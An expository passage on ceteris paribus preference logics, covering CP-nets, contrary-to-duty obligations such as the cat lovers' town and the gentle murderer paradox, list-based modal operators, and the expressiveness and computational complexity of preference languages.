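A user can therefore choose for each desire how much has to stay equal. She can't make W as large as possible for every desire, because the conflict between high pay and short hours would return. Wilson shows that simple conditions still guarantee consistency and allow a program to find the best outcomes efficiently.

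Both worlds in each of his comparisons satisfy u, so a conditional statement of this kind remains restricted however large W is.

The extra strength has a practical purpose. Wilson points out elsewhere that if a recommender system draws only weak inferences, it can be left with a huge number of products that no other product beats. Stronger inferences can shorten this list, but that helps only if the customer agrees with the comparisons used to shorten it.

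### Duties that apply when another is broken

If staying out of the rain were a duty, S2 would be a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies only once someone has broken another duty. Contracts contain many, such as a duty to pay compensation for late delivery. These obligations are a problem for standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of obligation, in which something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Nobody delivers late in an ideal world, so nobody there pays compensation for it.

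Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, try out CP-nets on the rules of an imaginary town of cat lovers:

- There should be no dogs.
- If there is a dog, there should be a fence.
- If there is no dog, there should be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it should be white.
- People may keep a cat or not.

The first three rules have the form of the raincoat net, with the dog in place of the rain and the fence in place of the coat. The net is acyclic and therefore consistent, and it gives this ranking:

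no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence

A fenced dog is better than an unfenced one but worse than no dog, as a contrary-to-duty obligation requires. The implied priority also makes a fence without a dog a less serious violation than a fenced dog, which may be what the mayor wants if the town dislikes dogs.

Calegari and colleagues treat the freedom to keep a cat as indifference. The town has no rule about bobcats, so they leave worlds with and without bobcats unranked. Philosophers of law call the first case strong permission and the second weak permission.

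Indifference is also risky here because strict indifference can't represent a freedom that brings its own duties, such as the freedom to drive, which brings a duty to buy insurance. Suppose the mayor adds that anyone who keeps a cat should buy a licence. A cat with a licence is then better than a cat without one. Since the town is indifferent between cat and no cat, all else being equal, a licence without a cat must also be better than neither. People without cats should therefore buy licences as well, and if the mayor denies this, her rules contradict each other.

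### Conditional duties as restricted preferences

Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022), in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic*, define conditional duties directly. In their logic, p is obligatory given r when two things hold:

- p and r are true together in at least one world;
- of any two r-worlds that differ on p and agree on every atomic statement not mentioned in p, the one with p is strictly better.

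The second clause is the restricted reading again, with every comparison strict. The first clause is missing from their earlier paper, *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (2020), and it changes the result for "if I am in the rain, I ought to be out of it". No world is both wet and dry, so the sentence was trivially true in the earlier version and is always false in the later one, and neither version captures its ordinary meaning.

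Loreggia and colleagues argue that a CP-net can represent a whole set of duties if each duty concerns a single atomic statement or its negation. But the construction in their proof turns "if there is a dog, there should be a fence" into two rows, the second of which forbids a fence if there is no dog. Their definition of a conditional duty supports only the first row. The second is harmless in the cat lovers' town, where the mayor has already made that rule. In a town without the rule, the construction would prohibit fences where there is no dog, even if nobody had objected to them. Calegari and colleagues add a row only for the stated condition.

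The philosopher James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer is a harder test. Its premises are that you ought not to kill, but that if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so in standard deontic logic a murderer's duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill, which contradicts the duty not to kill.

Loreggia and colleagues treat "you kill" and "you kill gently" as two atomic statements and exclude the impossible world in which you kill gently without killing. Three worlds remain: no killing, gentle killing and brutal killing. Both duties can then hold at once. In their example, no killing and gentle killing are equally good, and brutal killing is worse than either.

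That tie is a serious defect. The duty not to kill compares worlds that agree on whether you kill gently, so it ranks no killing above brutal killing. It doesn't rank no killing above gentle killing, because it could compare gentle killing only with the impossible world where you kill gently without killing. The logic would even allow gentle killing to be better than no killing, and a program with only these two duties would have no basis for preventing a gentle murder.

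The 2020 paper instead describes gentle killing with two atomic statements, "you kill" and "you act gently". All four combinations are possible, and the duty not to kill ranks killing gently below acting gently without killing. If gentleness makes no difference when nobody is killed, a world with a gentle killing is worse than any world without a killing, and a world with a brutal killing is worse still.

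## One notation for all the readings

The two treatments of gentle murder give different results because they use different atomic statements, which determine what stays equal in each comparison. A language can avoid this by having the speaker list what stays equal in each statement. If the list can contain any sentence, its meaning no longer depends on which statements are atomic. Suppose the atomic statements are "I wear a coat" and "I am dressed for the weather", the pair under which wearing a coat earlier failed to be a desire. The speaker can still hold the rain fixed by listing "I wear a coat exactly when I am dressed for the weather", which is true in the rainy worlds and false in the dry ones.

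### Worlds that agree on a list

Van Benthem and colleagues build such lists into a modal logic, a logic with operators for what is true in other worlds. If Γ is a list of sentences, their main operator has this truth condition:

⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at w when some world v is at least as good as w, agrees with w on every sentence in Γ, and makes φ true.

A second operator requires v to be strictly better than w, and a third ignores the ranking.

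Suppose Γ contains only "I stand in the rain", and the agent ranks the four worlds in her usual order. Then ⟨Γ⟩≤coat is true at rain-bare, because rain-coat is better and has the same weather. It is false at dry-bare, because the only dry world with a coat is worse.

Such formulas describe one world at a time, which is useful in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In this logic, that means no player has a strictly better world among those where everyone else's strategy is the same.

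A general desire also needs an operator that covers all worlds. The strict form of S2 becomes "for every world with rain and a coat, no world that is at least as good and agrees with it on Γ has rain and no coat". If the order is complete, those coatless worlds must be strictly worse. In an incomplete order they could also be unranked relative to the world with the coat, so this translation needs a complete order even though the logic does not.

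A finite list adds nothing to what the language can express. If Γ contains only "I have boots", ⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true when either of the following holds:

- I have boots, and some world at least as good has boots and φ;
- I have no boots, and some world at least as good has no boots and φ.

Without the list notation, a condition that holds ten sentences fixed would have to be written out as 1,024 cases, one for each combination of truth values. The main theorem gives a complete set of axioms for finite lists, meaning that every formula true in all models can be derived from them. Some of the axioms govern changes to the list. For example, if some world is at least as good as w and agrees with w on every sentence in a list, the same is true for any shorter list taken from it. Infinite lists, unlike finite ones, add expressive power, and van Benthem and colleagues leave the problem of finding axioms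 for infinite lists open.

They also test von Wright's principles. Amplification holds, but transitivity can fail when the list changes from one preference to the next, as it does if each preference holds fixed whatever it doesn't mention. They claim that transitivity holds for a constant list as long as the middle sentence is true in some world. That condition is too weak. Suppose the list contains only the rain, and consider two preferences:

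- "rain and a coat" over "dry";
- "dry" over "rain and no coat".

Both hold automatically, because no rainy world agrees with a dry one about the rain. Transitivity would then give S2, which an agent could still reject. For transitivity to hold, the middle sentence has to be true in at least one world in each group where the worlds agree on the list and the conclusion compares them.

### Alpha over beta, with F fixed

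Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, keep the list but replace the modal operators with a simpler form:

α ▷ β ‖ F

Here α and β are sentences and F is a list of sentences. The statement is true when every world where α is true is strictly better than every world where β is true that agrees with it on F. The weak form, α ⊵ β ‖ F, requires only that the first world be at least as good as the second. Statements can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The preference order must be complete, but this doesn't affect which comparisons follow from a consistent set of statements joined by "and".

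The notation doesn't add "and not" automatically, so someone who prefers ice cream to cake in von Wright's sense has to write the preference as "ice cream and no cake" over "cake and no ice cream".

All but one of the main readings of a conditional desire fit this form. In the table, r and p share no atomic statement. The first four rows use ⊵ and the last two use ▷.

| Reading | α | β | F | Can a compared world lie outside the condition? |
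|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted desire, "p given r" | r and p | r and not p | all atomic statements except those in p | no |
| "p and r" over "not p and r" | r and p | r and not p | all atomic statements except those in r and p | no |
| Implication reading | r implies p | r and not p | all atomic statements except those in r and p | yes, the α-world |
| Conjunction reading | r and p | not both r and p | all atomic statements except those in r and p | yes, the β-world |
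| CP-net row, u: x ≻ x′ | u and x | u and x′ | all features except the one with values x and x′ | no |
| Wilson's statement, u: x ≻ x′ [W] | u and x | u and x′ | all features except that one and those in W | no |

A strict desire in the 1991 logic takes two weak statements to express, because it requires only one comparison to be strict, whereas ▷ requires all of them to be. "Strictly p given r" becomes "r and p ⊵ r and not p ‖ F, and it is not the case that r and not p ⊵ r and p ‖ F".

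### Holding the condition fixed

Adding r to F turns the implication reading into a restricted desire, although the table makes the restricted and unrestricted readings look like different kinds of statement. Every β-world has r, so an α-world that agrees with it on r also has r, and since r implies p there, it has p as well. Adding r to F in the conjunction reading has the same effect. The three readings of S2 therefore differ only in whether the rain is held fixed and, if it isn't, in whether the dry worlds are α-worlds or β-worlds.

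A compound condition can be held fixed in two ways. Earlier, "coat over umbrella, given rain or snow" required three comparisons, and the version with "and" required nine. Listing "it rains" and "it snows" separately gives the three. Listing the single sentence "it rains or snows" gives the nine, because the weather can then change from rain to snow between the two worlds being compared.

Published definitions differ on this point. In his survey, Lang offers a form for conditional preferences that fixes only statements outside both the condition and the things desired, which corresponds to "and". In *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004) instead let the speaker list which atomic statements may vary, and she can include or leave out those in the condition.

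A statement stays true if α or β becomes more specific or if F gets longer, since each change can only remove pairs of worlds. Both unrestricted readings therefore entail the version with "and", which entails the restricted desire.

### Fixing too much

A program could fill in F using von Wright's rule, which fixes every atomic statement that the preference doesn't mention. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, found a problem with this rule when they added lists to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened. Their example is "If Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust."

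In David Lewis's theory, the claim "If Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is true if there is a holocaust in the worlds most similar to ours where he pushes it. Kit Fine objected that a world where a small miracle stops the missile is more similar to ours than one devastated by nuclear war. Girard and Triplett reply by fixing "a miracle prevents the launch" as false, which excludes the miracle worlds and makes the claim true.

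Von Wright's rule would also hold "the missile launches" false. In the model, whenever Nixon pushes the button, either the missile launches or a miracle stops it. If both are held false, there are no worlds where he pushes the button, so the claim is true only because there are no worlds in which to check it.

S2 can become trivial in the same way. Suppose the program's language also contains "I get wet", which is true exactly when the agent is in the rain without a coat. S2 doesn't mention getting wet, so von Wright's rule compares only worlds that agree on it. The two rainy worlds, one with a coat and one without, differ on it, so the rule no longer compares them, and S2 holds even for someone who hates coats. A speaker who writes her own list of what to hold fixed can leave "I get wet" off it.

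### Why the best-world reading does not fit

The table does not include Boutilier's reading of "p if r", on which the best worlds with r all have p. In a finite, complete order, this reading requires *some* world with r and p to be strictly better than every world with r and not p, whereas the form α ▷ β ‖ F always compares *every* α-world with every β-world that agrees with it on F.

The difference appears only when there is more than one rainy world with a coat. If the agent can walk or swim, there are two. The best-world reading of S2 holds if the best rainy outing is either a walk or a swim in a coat. Whichever of the two comes first, the other can rank anywhere below it, even last. So no two worlds are in the same order in every ranking that satisfies S2. A set of statements joined by "and" requires particular pairs of worlds to be in a particular order, so no such set has the same meaning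 as S2.

"Or" makes the translation possible. S2 is true on the best-world reading when either of these statements is true:

- "rain, coat and walk" ▷ "rain and no coat", with F empty;
- "rain, coat and swim" ▷ "rain and no coat", with F empty.

Each additional atomic statement doubles the number of alternatives. The modal logic of van Benthem and colleagues needs only one formula, because it can express directly that r is true in some world and that "r implies p" is true in every world at least as good as that one. This is the main clause of Boutilier's definition, and van Benthem and colleagues credit him with first treating preferences this way. The worst-world reading of Dubois and colleagues has the same pattern, since it requires some world with r and not p to be worse than every world with r and p.

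### Adding one comparison at a time

A statement splits into parts when α or β contains "or". Each unrestricted reading of S2 splits into restricted S2 and a second statement. On the implication reading, the second statement is "dry ⊵ in the rain without a coat". On the conjunction reading, it is "in the rain with a coat ⊵ dry". In each case, the second statement compares both dry worlds with one of the rainy worlds, so the speaker must accept or reject two comparisons between dry and rainy worlds together.

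With direct statements, she can choose. For example, she can keep S2 and S3 restricted and add just one comparison, that rain with a coat is worse than dry weather with one:

dry and coat ▷ rain and coat ‖ F

This is only half of S1 but, with strict S2 and S3, it is enough to give her usual order.

If she has never thought about wearing a coat on a dry day, she can make a more cautious statement, "dry and no coat ▷ rain and coat ‖ F". It leaves open where dry-coat ranks below dry-bare, so it allows the same three strict rankings as Boutilier's reading. The employer with the burglar alarm can likewise state that an empty office with the alarm on is better than an occupied one with it off. The program then won't infer that she prefers an empty office with the alarm off to a late worker. No CP-net row can express her statement, because the two outcomes it compares differ in two features. Bienvenu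 and colleagues describe a later language of Wilson's that allows such comparisons.

These additions can't produce a contradiction if they all rank dry worlds above wet ones and the other desires are consistent and each restricted to either rain or dry weather. A set of statements joined by "and" is contradictory only if some chain of comparisons leads from a world back to itself and includes a strict comparison. Here, a chain that crosses from dry to wet can't return. If some of the additions rank wet worlds above dry ones, the program has to check for loops.

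Bienvenu and colleagues illustrate such a mixture with someone shopping online for an outgoing flight, a return flight, a hotel night and a book. She would rather have both flights than neither, and neither than just one, whatever else she buys. She wants the hotel if she has both flights, and otherwise she doesn't. She wants the book in any case. Both desires about the hotel are restricted, and the comparisons between travelling and staying at home are separate statements. Because F excludes the book for both hotel desires, satisfying those desires always matters more to her than having the book.

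A designer can also use "or" to record that something doesn't affect a preference, without knowing which way the preference goes. For example, "coat ⊵ no coat in the rain, or no coat ⊵ coat in the rain", with the dog's fleas held fixed in both parts, means that the fleas don't change the agent's preference about coats in the rain.

### Which rankings a language can express

Coste-Marquis and colleagues compare eight languages by the preference orders they can express. CP-nets can't express every order, but ceteris paribus statements can, including incomplete orders, if the language also allows statements of indifference. α and β can each describe a single world in full, so a speaker can list her comparisons one by one.

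Weighted penalties and System Z's completion of best-world desires can express every complete order but no incomplete one. A program that uses either therefore can't leave wet and dry worlds unranked. Without a completion rule, best-world desires can't express every complete order. The swimming case suggests why, since on that reading S2 didn't rank any pair of rainy worlds.

Two languages that can express the same order may need very different amounts of space to do so. Suppose an agent strictly ranks all 1,024 worlds that ten atomic statements allow. Ten ceteris paribus statements can be enough:

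- x₁ ▷ not x₁, with F empty;
- x₂ ▷ not x₂ ‖ x₁;
- and so on, up to x₁₀ ▷ not x₁₀ ‖ x₁, …, x₉.

Any two worlds differ first on some xᵢ, and the i-th statement ranks them. Ten penalties of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 also give every world a different total. System Z needs at least 1,023 desires to do the same, because each desire adds at most one level to the ranking.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that none of the eight languages is the most compact for every order. Many ceteris paribus statements are needed when an agent is indifferent between each world and its opposite, in which every atomic statement has the other truth value, and makes no other comparisons. For example, she might choose black or white for each of ten garments and not mind if all the colours are reversed. Opposite outfits differ in every garment, so a statement that ties them can hold nothing fixed. Each statement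 can cover only one pair of outfits without adding unwanted ties, so she needs 512 statements for the 1,024 outfits.

That result assumes that only atomic statements can stay fixed. In the notation of Bienvenu and colleagues, F can also contain sentences such as "the shoes and the bag are the same colour". If F contains nine such sentences that link the garments in a chain, two different outfits agree on F exactly when they are opposites. The single statement "true ⊵ true ‖ F" then ties each outfit with its opposite and compares no other pairs.

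### How hard the notation is to use

A program can show that one world ranks above another by finding a chain of comparisons, much like the flips in a CP-net. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that this problem and the test for contradictions are both PSPACE-complete, as they are for CP-nets with cycles. The same holds for von Wright's logic and for the 1991 logic, so the explicit list does not raise the complexity class of either problem. For the full modal logic of van Benthem and colleagues, the test for contradictions is NEXPTIME-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. If a widely held conjecture is true, this makes it harder than the same test in the other logics.

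Reasoning becomes much easier if F is always empty. A program can build a graph with one point for each statement and an arrow from one statement to another whenever some world satisfies the β of the first and the α of the second. A loop that includes a strict statement means the statements contradict each other. If every α and β is a list of atoms and negated atoms, and all worlds are possible, checking for such a loop takes polynomial time.

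But an empty F brings back the all-against-all reading. For example, the rules "high pay ▷ low pay" and "short hours ▷ long hours" might both have an empty F. A badly paid job can have short hours, so an arrow leads from the pay rule to the hours rule. A job with long hours can be well paid, so another arrow leads back. The program quickly finds that the two rules contradict each other.
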